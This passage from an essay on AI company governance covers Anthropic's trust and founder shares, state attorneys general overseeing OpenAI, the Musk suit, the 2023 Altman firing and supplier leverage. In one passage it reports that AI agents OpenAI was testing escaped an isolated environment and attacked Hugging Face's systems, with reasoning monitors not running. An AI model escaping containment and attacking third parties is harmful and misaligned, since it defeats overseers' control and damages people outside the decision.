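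4. If the employees support the trust, the director leaves. If they support the committee, the director stays and the launch goes ahead.
5. After a removal, the trust nominates a replacement. The committee can object again and call another employee vote.

The extra safeguard covers only one of the four Class T seats, but whoever holds it can decide the outcome when the board is divided. The trust fills three seats alone, and the founders' vote fills three. Mowshowitz therefore concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But they would need the committee's help, and they could block the trust's choice but not install their own director.

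Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on the company's nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require this committee to be independent of management, but KSL explains that the trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from the rule. The trust's power therefore allows her to help decide whether to challenge the trust.

There is a good argument for letting employees settle such a dispute. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff had no vote and threatened to leave instead. A vote on one director lets employees object without putting the company at risk, and many know enough about the technology to judge whether the trust is being reasonable. But employees may also own shares that would lose value in a delay, and they work for the executives whose launch the trust wants to stop. The vote will protect safety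 only if enough employees put their technical judgment ahead of these pressures.

### What remains of the investor override

The old investor override appears to remain in place, at least after the founders' control ends. According to 凤凰网, the trust then continues until 85% of the ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until the trustees decide to withdraw and the board approves. This account is based on press coverage of the registration statement, not on the final prospectus. The coverage does not make clear whether stockholders can use the override while the Class F share exists, or whether the founders' special votes would count.

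If the 50.1% counted, nobody could reach 85% without the founders. If only Class A shares counted, the founders' ordinary shares would come to roughly 14% of the total, just short of what they would need to block the vote, though a few sympathetic stockholders could make up the difference. But each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which could shrink the founders' combined share to about 3% unless the recipients kept the shares and voted with them.

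### What stock returns can show

Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of voting stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with this dual-class structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

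These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that founders mainly use control to enrich themselves at investors' expense. But they don't prove that founder control caused the higher returns. Investors are more likely to accept weak voting rights from a company that already looks exceptional, so the best companies may have been the ones able to demand founder control.

The advantage also seems to fade. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that young dual-class companies had higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but that the premium disappeared about six to nine years after listing. In *Sticking Around Too Long?*, Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found that older dual-class companies lost value relative to single-class ones and became less efficient and less innovative. A founder's special insight may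 matter most when a company is young. Founders also tend to sell shares while keeping their votes, which shifts more of the cost of their decisions to other stockholders. At Anthropic, the co-founders' option to end their control comes only after ten years, when the average premium has already disappeared.

None of these studies measures safety. A stock price reflects harm to outsiders only if investors expect that harm to cost the company money through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. In the worked example from incomplete-contract theory, investors gained most from releasing the model regardless of the test results, and that policy was the worst of the three for society. Founder-controlled companies that cut their testing could therefore have excellent returns until a disaster occurred, and even afterwards if most of the harm fell on other people.

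### Large stakes and changes of mind

Critics can object that founders are investors too. Each Anthropic co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price, but these stakes are small fractions of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned about 2%, one of the smallest holdings in recent decades for a founder-CEO taking a company public.

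Founders who own a small share of the company give up less money when they act on conscience. In the worked example, releasing a model with a serious hazard brings the investors $8 billion and costs the public $23 billion. People who owned the whole company would delay the release only if they counted each dollar of public harm as a loss of at least 35 cents to themselves. Founders who owned a tenth of it would gain $0.8 billion from the release, so they would delay it if they counted each dollar of harm as a loss of 3.5 cents. At 2% ownership, the threshold falls below one cent. Because the founders control the vote, they also have less excuse than a small stockholder for feeling that their choice makes no difference.

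By the same arithmetic, founders can be too cautious. If they owned a tenth of the company and gave public harm a weight of more than about 26 cents, they would delay even for the mild hazard, although society would be better off with a release.

The calculation favors founders because it includes only financial motives. A chief executive may care more about beating a rival or being the first to build a famous technology than about money. The pledge to give away 80% also doesn't entirely remove the financial motive, since founders who want to fund a cause will still care how much they have to give.

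Founders can also change their minds. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. Critics have since accused the company of abandoning the motto, according to the Associated Press, and in February 2025 the company dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. By then its two founders together held a majority of the votes, enough to protect the pledge from other stockholders, but founders' votes can't secure a promise that the founders no longer support.

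The founders who control Meta and SpaceX can resist investors who want a faster launch, but neither company has an independent trust that can appoint directors to resist the founder. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga, and Elon Musk also holds power through a dual-class structure at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Musk started xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, and the company gave up that status within about a year. If Anthropic's founders chose to proceed with a dangerous launch, the trust's four directors could outvote the founders' directors, provided the one in the designated seat held firm.

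## The case for giving public authorities the last word

Trustees, investors, founders and staff get their power over an AI developer from documents that the company and its backers agreed among themselves. Most of the people an unsafe model could harm never signed those documents. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from what should have been an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A letter to OpenAI from fifteen state attorneys general (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 hostile actions. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decisions about how to run the test and which safeguards to leave off.

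In the worked example from incomplete-contract theory, the public bore 92% of the harm from an unsafe release but could not join the bargaining. Elected officials already act for the public, can demand a company's documents, and earn nothing from a launch. They could decide whether the launch goes ahead, or leave that decision to the company and sue if it breaks a legal duty. With OpenAI, state officials have mostly relied on threatening to sue, and their strongest threat was based on charity law.

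### Why a charity answers to the attorney general

A nonprofit's directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents. It has no stockholders who could sue them for misusing its money, and the people it is supposed to benefit are usually too scattered to check how it is used. State law therefore gives the job of checking to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's nonprofit answers to Delaware's attorney general, because it is incorporated there, and to California's, who supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state even if incorporated elsewhere.

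A charity's board cannot simply vote to abandon its purpose, whereas a shoe company can become a software company if its board and stockholders agree. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2025) cites a rule that any action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is beyond the charity's legal powers. A deal that poses such a threat may not be binding even if directors with nothing to gain from it approved it.

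Donors usually can't enforce the purpose, because an unconditional gift belongs to the charity once they have made it. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor is like a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career. A donor who attaches a specific condition has a stronger position. One donor endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the gift's terms. In 2005 a California court let that donor sue.

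Members of the public are in the weakest position to sue, because charities might spend much of their money on lawyers if anyone could. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, as a federal judge recounts in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. That year the state's supreme court also allowed trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" to sue, partly because relying on the attorney general alone was impractical.

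The attorney general enforces the charity's purpose but does not run the charity. If OpenAI's safety committee studied the test results carefully and approved a launch in good faith, it would probably have met its duty, even if the attorney general would have waited three months. The directors keep the residual control rights, and the state can step in only if they go beyond what the purpose allows.

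### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's December 2024 proposal to end its nonprofit's control was the main test of this power. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October after news of the plan emerged, and coordinated it with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain asked both attorneys general to make OpenAI explain how its restructuring plan would serve its mission, and to stop any restructuring that removed the nonprofit's control. Sam Altman had told Congress in 2023 that the existing safeguards kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and the letter asked why they had become obstacles a year later. It also warned that the plan would change who could go to court. The attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit's duty to the public, but only stockholders could sue the new company's directors over how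 they balanced profit and mission, and stockholders would have a financial reason to push for profit.

OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) objected that a controlling stockholder can normally elect directors but not manage the business. Because the attorneys general had authority only over the nonprofit, they could not oversee any power it lost. The coalition asked for a certificate of incorporation that put the mission first in every decision. It also asked for the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss the company's directors and executives. Failing that, it wanted another enforcer as independent as the attorneys general.

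Meanwhile, a separate petition to Bonta raised questions about how far his authority extended and whether California or Delaware law applied. OpenAI (2025) replied that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

The two attorneys general also applied the mission to a danger it did not describe. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex (2025). OpenAI's 2015 certificate had no rule about teenagers confiding in chatbots, and chatbots like ChatGPT did not yet exist.

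The terms they obtained in October 2025 kept some of the safeguards listed in the coalition's April letter but not others. The letter follows OpenAI in using "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that operates largely on its own and does most work of economic value better than people can.

| Safeguard before the restructuring | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | On safety and security only |
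| Leaders owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | The Foundation's directors still do |
| A cap on investors' profits, with the rest going to the nonprofit | Gone |
| A majority of independent directors | Kept, but the company's board judges who is independent |
| Any AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The Foundation has a right of access to the company's research and models |
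| A promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI | The company must publish the Charter, which contains the promise |

The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors but has no stated power to dismiss its executives. The attorneys general therefore preserved much more nonprofit control than OpenAI had first proposed, but less than the nonprofit had before. They did this without winning a lawsuit. They had a strong bargaining position for about a year because OpenAI needed to know that the states would not challenge its new structure.

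### What the states can still do

California's memorandum gives the attorney general several continuing rights. Some of its strongest powers, however, belong to the Foundation.

| Type of right | What the memorandum provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days' warning before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker rights for its special shares, or a headquarters outside California | Does not cover a model's release |
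| Information | Meetings with Foundation directors twice a year and with senior company staff every quarter, and a copy of the contract that sets out the safety committee's right of approval | The public sees neither |
| Expert help | Outside experts at the Foundation's expense | Only for reviewing changes that require the 21 days' notice |
| Observation | The safety committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings | The state has no observer of its own |
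| Consent | The Foundation must approve certain major changes | The state has no vote |
| Enforcement | A San Francisco court hears disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent | The state must find the breach and prove it |

The 21 days begin only when the attorney general has all the important facts, so a vague letter from OpenAI would not start them. Bonta would then have three weeks to object or prepare a lawsuit, but the memorandum does not let him veto the change. Delaware is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance. If the safety team asked for a three-month delay and the company refused, neither state would have a right to be told before the launch.

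There is little public evidence of how the states have used these rights. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that it knew of nothing that would have triggered the 21-day notice, and that the content of the regular meetings was secret. One term had a visible effect that month, when Paul Christiano's appointment met the memorandum's requirement for a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, points out that this happened about six weeks before the deadline.

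The states' most forceful actions in 2026 have relied at least partly on laws that apply to any company. In June, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The fifteen who wrote about the Hugging Face attack in August cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could run the tests safely.

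California opened a formal investigation of the attack and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware has also served a subpoena, according to a November report (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

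Later that month California sued the Foundation and the company. It accused OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in its heading. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

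California could bring similar claims against a developer that no charity controls, so the case for public enforcement does not depend on a company's founding promises. But the suit was filed about four months after the attack. A court case that slow could punish a reckless launch, but it could not settle a dispute over a three-month delay in time for the model's release.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

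Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. He helped found the nonprofit and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He also accused Microsoft of helping the others breach their duties.

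Some of his evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.

OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to sue. It also pointed out that Musk had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own the money and normally pass it on as the donor suggests. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She held that Musk could sue because he was the donor and had a special interest in how OpenAI used the money. She added that barring suits by donors who use intermediaries would weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts. She left it to a jury to decide whether Musk had attached the two conditions.

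The jury never reached that question. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported on 18 May. He had sued in August 2024, so his claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its cap on profits. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI replied that he had stopped his direct donations in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. The jury found for Microsoft on the same ground, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

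Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled, and if he had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyer argued in closing that Musk's gifts came without conditions, and the verdict did not settle whether they did. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

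The case shows how hard it is for a private person to stop a gradual change. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property into it, and took larger investments from Microsoft in 2021 and 2023. A donor who sued over the first step might have struggled to show much harm, but waiting to see the full effect could mean missing the deadline to sue. Musk is also an awkward representative of the public because he owns a rival AI developer that would benefit from OpenAI's collapse, whereas an attorney general has no commercial motive of that kind.

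### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

A PBC that is not under a charity's control has even fewer outside enforcers. Its customers and neighbours cannot sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit. Only stockholders can, and section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires those who sue to own together at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only $2 million worth of shares when that is less than 2%.

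A stock market listing therefore makes such a suit far easier to bring. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, stockholders would together need about 24,000 shares, which a small group of employees or a charity could own. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly. The company was worth about $500 billion at its restructuring, so a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion.

Stockholders have little reason to sue to enforce the mission of a public benefit corporation (PBC). When Not For Private Gain wrote in May 2025, none had succeeded in any reported case, more than a decade after Delaware created the form. Directors can meet their duty to balance interests so easily that a stockholder who objected to a launch would probably lose, and winning would reduce most stockholders' profits. The coalition concluded that an attorney general has no direct authority over a PBC's decision to favour profit unless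 the company commits a crime. California's later suit suggests that attorneys general have more authority than that, because nuisance and consumer laws can also cover decisions that endanger or mislead the public.

### Can officials judge a safety decision?

Judges and state lawyers would struggle to verify whether a model needed more testing, and might punish a sensible decision because it turned out badly. Experts can help only if officials have enough money and time to consult them.

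Many questions about safety are easier, however. A court can find out whether a company checked that its test environment was sealed, whether anyone monitored the models, and whether directors discussed lost revenue when the law required them to ignore it. Not For Private Gain notes that, in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI acknowledged its tools for monitoring its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", a fact a judge can understand without special knowledge of AI.

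Penalties can also improve a company's decisions without an official making them. In the worked example, investors are $8 billion better off if they release the model despite the grave hazard, so an expected penalty above that amount would change their choice. If the state won only half of such cases, the penalty would have to exceed $16 billion. The investors would still release the model with the mild hazard, which is the best result for society, if the penalty for its smaller harm were much lower. But this approach works worst for the greatest disasters, because no company could pay a large enough penalty.

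### Elections and competition between states

California and Delaware elect their attorneys general. A new attorney general could drop a lawsuit, neglect the quarterly meetings or agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum. Officials may also use their power for purposes unrelated to safety, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government may want a developer to accept fewer restrictions. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies give the federal government 5% of their shares, and the government would then have a financial interest in their success.

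The record of 2026 somewhat eases concern about partisanship. Bonta and Jennings are Democrats, and the fifteen attorneys general who signed the August letter are Republicans, so a company that waits for one friendly official to take office may still have to answer to many others. But this protection depends on public concern, and officials may lose interest in a danger that has not yet caused a visible accident.

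States also compete for companies. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from businesses that incorporate there. When Delaware announced its deal with OpenAI, Senator Chris Coons said the agreement "reinforces Delaware’s position at the forefront of corporate governance" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The governor stressed that OpenAI had always called Delaware its corporate home (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025).

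California had similar interests. Its memorandum mentions jobs, tax revenue and an economic benefit of more than $1 billion a year. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a commitment to stay in the state, alongside safety, among the concessions Bonta had won. An official who wants to keep a large employer has a reason to avoid making its safety terms too expensive.

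Overlapping authority makes it harder for a developer to escape oversight by moving. OpenAI could try to reincorporate outside Delaware, but California would still supervise a charity that held assets or did business there. Other states can apply their consumer laws if their residents use the product. OpenAI is neither incorporated nor headquartered in any of the fifteen states behind the August letter.

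### Approval before a structure is weakened

Officials could also have a veto over changes to a developer's governance but not over its launches. Under such a rule, the OpenAI Foundation would need the attorney general's consent to give up its right to appoint the company's directors. At present it only has to give notice. Not For Private Gain came close to this idea in its second letter by asking that the nonprofit's powers be "durable and protected from amendment or dilution".

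Health care provides a precedent. Section 5914 of California's Corporations Code requires a nonprofit that runs a hospital to get the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets to a for-profit company. The rule protects a charitable purpose when the charity is most likely to lose control of it.

Besley and Ghatak's condition that the owner of a public good cannot easily give it away is another reason for such a rule. An approval requirement would make it harder for guardians to give up their powers under pressure from investors or managers. Officials could also apply it without knowing whether a particular model is safe, because a lawyer can compare a board's powers before and after a change.

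The veto would create its own risk of hold-up. If a developer had already spent billions and urgently needed a new structure to raise more, the state could demand local jobs or offices in return for its consent. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting officials refuse only changes that weaken the mission's protection, and by letting the company appeal in court.

Founders might also avoid creating guardians if they would later need permission to remove them. Delaying the rule for several years, or until a company had reached a certain size, would leave time to correct early mistakes, as Anthropic's advisers wanted for its trust. But the rule would still have no effect at a developer such as Meta, which has no independent guardian to protect.

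## Whether legal control holds against those who supply money, computing power and labour

Guardians, investors, founders and attorneys general would all govern an AI developer through legal rights, such as the right to choose directors or sue the company. Those rights can fail if the people who must carry out a decision refuse. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. Sceptics about guardians cite this reversal as proof that legal control fails under pressure, while defenders reply that a more careful board could have won.

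### Boards that know less than managers

Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* when formal authority, the legal right to decide, brings real authority over the outcome. In their model, a principal, such as a board, hires an agent, such as a management team, to find and carry out a project. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each side. The principal has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise its own probability by working harder, at a cost of gₚ(E) for the principal and gₐ(e) for the agent.

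The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. His favourite brings her αB on average, and hers brings him βb, where α and β are between 0 and 1 and measure how well their interests match. If she has formal authority, she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − gₚ(E)

and he can expect

E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − gₐ(e)

A principal who knows the projects picks the one she prefers. If she does not know them, she approves whatever the agent proposes, because a blind choice could be far worse. Suppose a board learns enough to judge a plan 20% of the time, and its managers do so 90% of the time. The board then makes 20% of the decisions and the managers make 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough to act.

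Each side chooses its effort so that a little more information is worth just what it costs:

(1 − αe)B = gₚ′(E)

(1 − E)b = gₐ′(e)

The board therefore investigates less when it trusts its managers or expects them to investigate. Managers put in less effort when the board is likely to overrule them, and they may also keep quiet. In the model, an agent helps the principal investigate only if β exceeds e, so guardians can expect the least help from well-informed managers who disagree with them.

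A principal who approves a project without knowing what it involves is assumed to prefer the agent's project to none, and that assumption fits AI safety badly. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one project would harm the principal, who can then withhold approval until the agent proves that he is not proposing it. Guardians who prefer no launch to a dangerous one could likewise refuse to approve a launch until they have seen the test results, provided they can check them.

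### Power that can leave the company

The agent in this model has no reason to quit, because no decision leaves him worse off than having no project. Employees and suppliers in real companies can leave, and some can take much of the company's value with them. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that power can come from ownership or from access to a critical resource, such as a machine, an idea or a talented person. Someone with access who learns to work well with the resource becomes hard to replace. Access can encourage this specialisation better than ownership does, because the power from access depends more on having made the right investment.

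In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales illustrate the idea with the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors still owned the agency, but it had lost much of what made it valuable. Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have decided much earlier who reported to whom and which clients each person saw, so that fewer executives and clients depended on the chairman.

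### Five days at OpenAI

The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors in November 2023. Two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Data Center Dynamics lists the other four as chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, a majority could remove a director without giving a cause. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat and no vote.

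On Friday 17 November the other four directors removed Altman as chief executive and took both him and Brockman off the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. Brockman then quit the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Altman spent the weekend negotiating his return. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch (Tech Monitor, 2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

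The staff answered on Monday with a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign. The letter had 505 signatures in early reports. By the afternoon more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 by the end of the day, or 97% of the staff. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier.

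The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. They also accused the directors of telling executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". Weiss recounts that investors were considering writing off their entire holdings.

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out until late on Tuesday, when OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the remaining seat. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board.

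### What witnesses later said about motives

In May 2026, witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit explained much of what the directors had not. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that former directors and executives also described him as resisting the board's oversight. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings".

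This testimony describes a dispute more about honesty and oversight than about the safety of a particular model. Such a dispute still matters for safety, because directors can make little use of their formal authority if they cannot trust what managers tell them. The directors may have thought that dismissing the chief executive was their only way to recover real authority.

Nadella's testimony suggests that Microsoft's offer was largely defensive. Courthouse News reported that he feared OpenAI's employees would leave in large numbers, and that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. Microsoft also had customers who relied on OpenAI's models. It could have made the offer only to protect its investment, without any view on who should run OpenAI, and still have strengthened the staff's threat.

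Altman said he returned to OpenAI because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer pressed him about his conditions for returning, which according to California Insider included the old board's departure and Nadella's approval of the new one. If that is correct, Microsoft, a supplier with no vote on the board, helped choose the directors responsible for protecting OpenAI's mission.

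The staff's motives are harder to establish. They told the board that it lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and many may have meant it. They also had money at stake. At the price set for the pending sale of employees' shares, a stake worth $1 million a year earlier would be worth about $2.8 million. Sutskever estimated in 2026 that his own stake was worth about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported. Yet he had voted for the dismissal, so a large stake did not determine how a person would act.

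### Why a lawful decision failed

Employees will usually carry out an order they dislike if staying is worth more to them than their best outside offer minus what they would lose by moving. An OpenAI researcher who left by herself would normally have lost a lot: her colleagues, the models she worked on and the computers she needed to run experiments.

Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's staff would lose much less by leaving. Microsoft had the computers and already held a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, though not to any future artificial general intelligence. If the whole staff moved, each researcher would also keep her colleagues. Other companies were recruiting too. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) names Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, alongside Nadella.

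Staying became less valuable at the same time. If most of her colleagues left, a researcher who obeyed the board would work at a mostly empty company and own nearly worthless shares. Each new signature made staying riskier, which may explain why people signed so quickly. The board had the legal right to appoint any chief executive it liked, but it could give the staff almost no reason to stay.

However, the letter was only a threat, and the employees gave up very little by signing it. Nobody knows how many of the 747 would have moved to Microsoft, and the directors could have found out only by risking the company.

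### Weiss on guardians who have to compromise

Weiss argues from cases like this one that a company's formal structure describes only part of who controls it, and often the less important part. Venture capitalists gain influence by paying in stages, since a company that is running out of cash must listen to whoever might fund the next round. Large technology companies can offer computing power and data as well as money. A founder can demand a great deal without holding extra votes if their departure would leave investors with a company worth little.

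Weiss's argument applies even when guardians are neither weak nor dishonest. In his example, a startup's guardians want only what is best for society. A safety feature would make its product 10 units more valuable to society but somewhat less profitable. The only investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases the product at once, without the feature. If the company closes, society gets 0. The first three columns below follow Weiss's example, and the last adds what would happen if the investor had legal control and cared only about profit.

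| Product's value to society without the feature | Guardians in control, no threat | Guardians in control, investor threatens | Investor in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0 (no release) | 0 (no release) | −15 |
| −5 | 5 (release with the feature) | 0 (company closes) | −5 |
| 5 | 15 (release with the feature) | 5 (release without it) | 5 |

When the product would be useful even without the feature, the guardians give in to the investor, because a flawed product is better for society than none. Only people who wanted to minimise risk above all else could ignore the investor, and Weiss thinks such people would make bad decisions for society in other ways.

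The last column weakens his case against guardians. Even under threat, they prevent the two harmful releases that an investor in control would allow. Legal control is worth 15 units in the first row, 5 in the second and nothing in the third. The third row is probably the most common situation for an AI developer, since most new models do some good and could be safer.

Weiss also assumes the investor has a lot of power. An investor who closes the company loses its own money, so guardians might doubt a threat to do so, especially if other investors are available. OpenAI's directors faced a different problem in 2023. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, much the same work would have continued without any guardians. The directors could have seen that as worse than Weiss's zero, which would have given them a stronger reason to settle.

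Weiss concludes that policymakers should be sceptical of guardian structures. He would not make them a standard for every important AI startup, partly because they may deter investors and skilled staff, and because outsiders may be worse than founders at recognising a technical danger. He wants officials to ask which backers and workers a company most depends on before they decide whether a structure protects the public or whether its removal is cause for alarm. This advice is useful, but his example is a reason both to preserve guardians' powers and not to rely on them alone.

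### What Anthropic's suppliers could withhold

Anthropic depends on several suppliers, some of which also own its shares or lend it money. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) takes most of the figures below from the registration statement. The figures for Broadcom, a chip maker, come from KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, and Rijo confirms the size of the loan from the published agreement.

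| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | What the supplier could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Up to $15 billion of further finance, which depends on computing-capacity milestones |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through July 2033 | Up to $10 billion of further finance, which depends partly on revenue targets |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | Capacity beyond the contract |
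| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, on terms that run into 2029 | All its capacity, on 90 days' notice, after initial terms end in January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion for a five-year chip lease | Up to $42 billion of credit towards the rent |

Nearly all of these companies hold non-voting Class N shares. Five of the seven technology companies that bought such shares alongside the public offering already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Amazon's stake is 14.6% in the final prospectus, above the 12% cap in the October filing. Either Amazon waived the cap, as the filing allowed, or the two documents count the shares differently.

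Suppliers without votes cannot elect directors, but they can still exercise their contractual rights. SpaceXAI's right to end its contract is the clearest threat, because SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and competes with Anthropic. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Losing that capacity on three months' notice could disrupt training and service to customers, although SpaceXAI would lose the income.

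Google's financing is tied more directly to safety through undisclosed revenue targets for Anthropic. If Anthropic delayed a launch for safety reasons and missed a target as a result, Google could defer some of its money without having to object to the delay. Anthropic says it has exceeded every target so far.

Broadcom's terms become harsher if Anthropic gets into trouble. Notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a breach carry 13%, which would add $400 million a year on $10 billion of debt. Some defaults could also make much of the lease payable immediately while restricting the credit meant to cover it. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest". But Broadcom also needs Anthropic, which should become its largest computing customer in 2027.

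Suppliers can put pressure on guardians without making threats. Anthropic must make minimum payments to Microsoft, Google and Amazon even if it leaves the computers idle. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, an average of $17.7 billion a quarter. That is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Managers can remind the trustees of those bills whenever someone proposes a delay.

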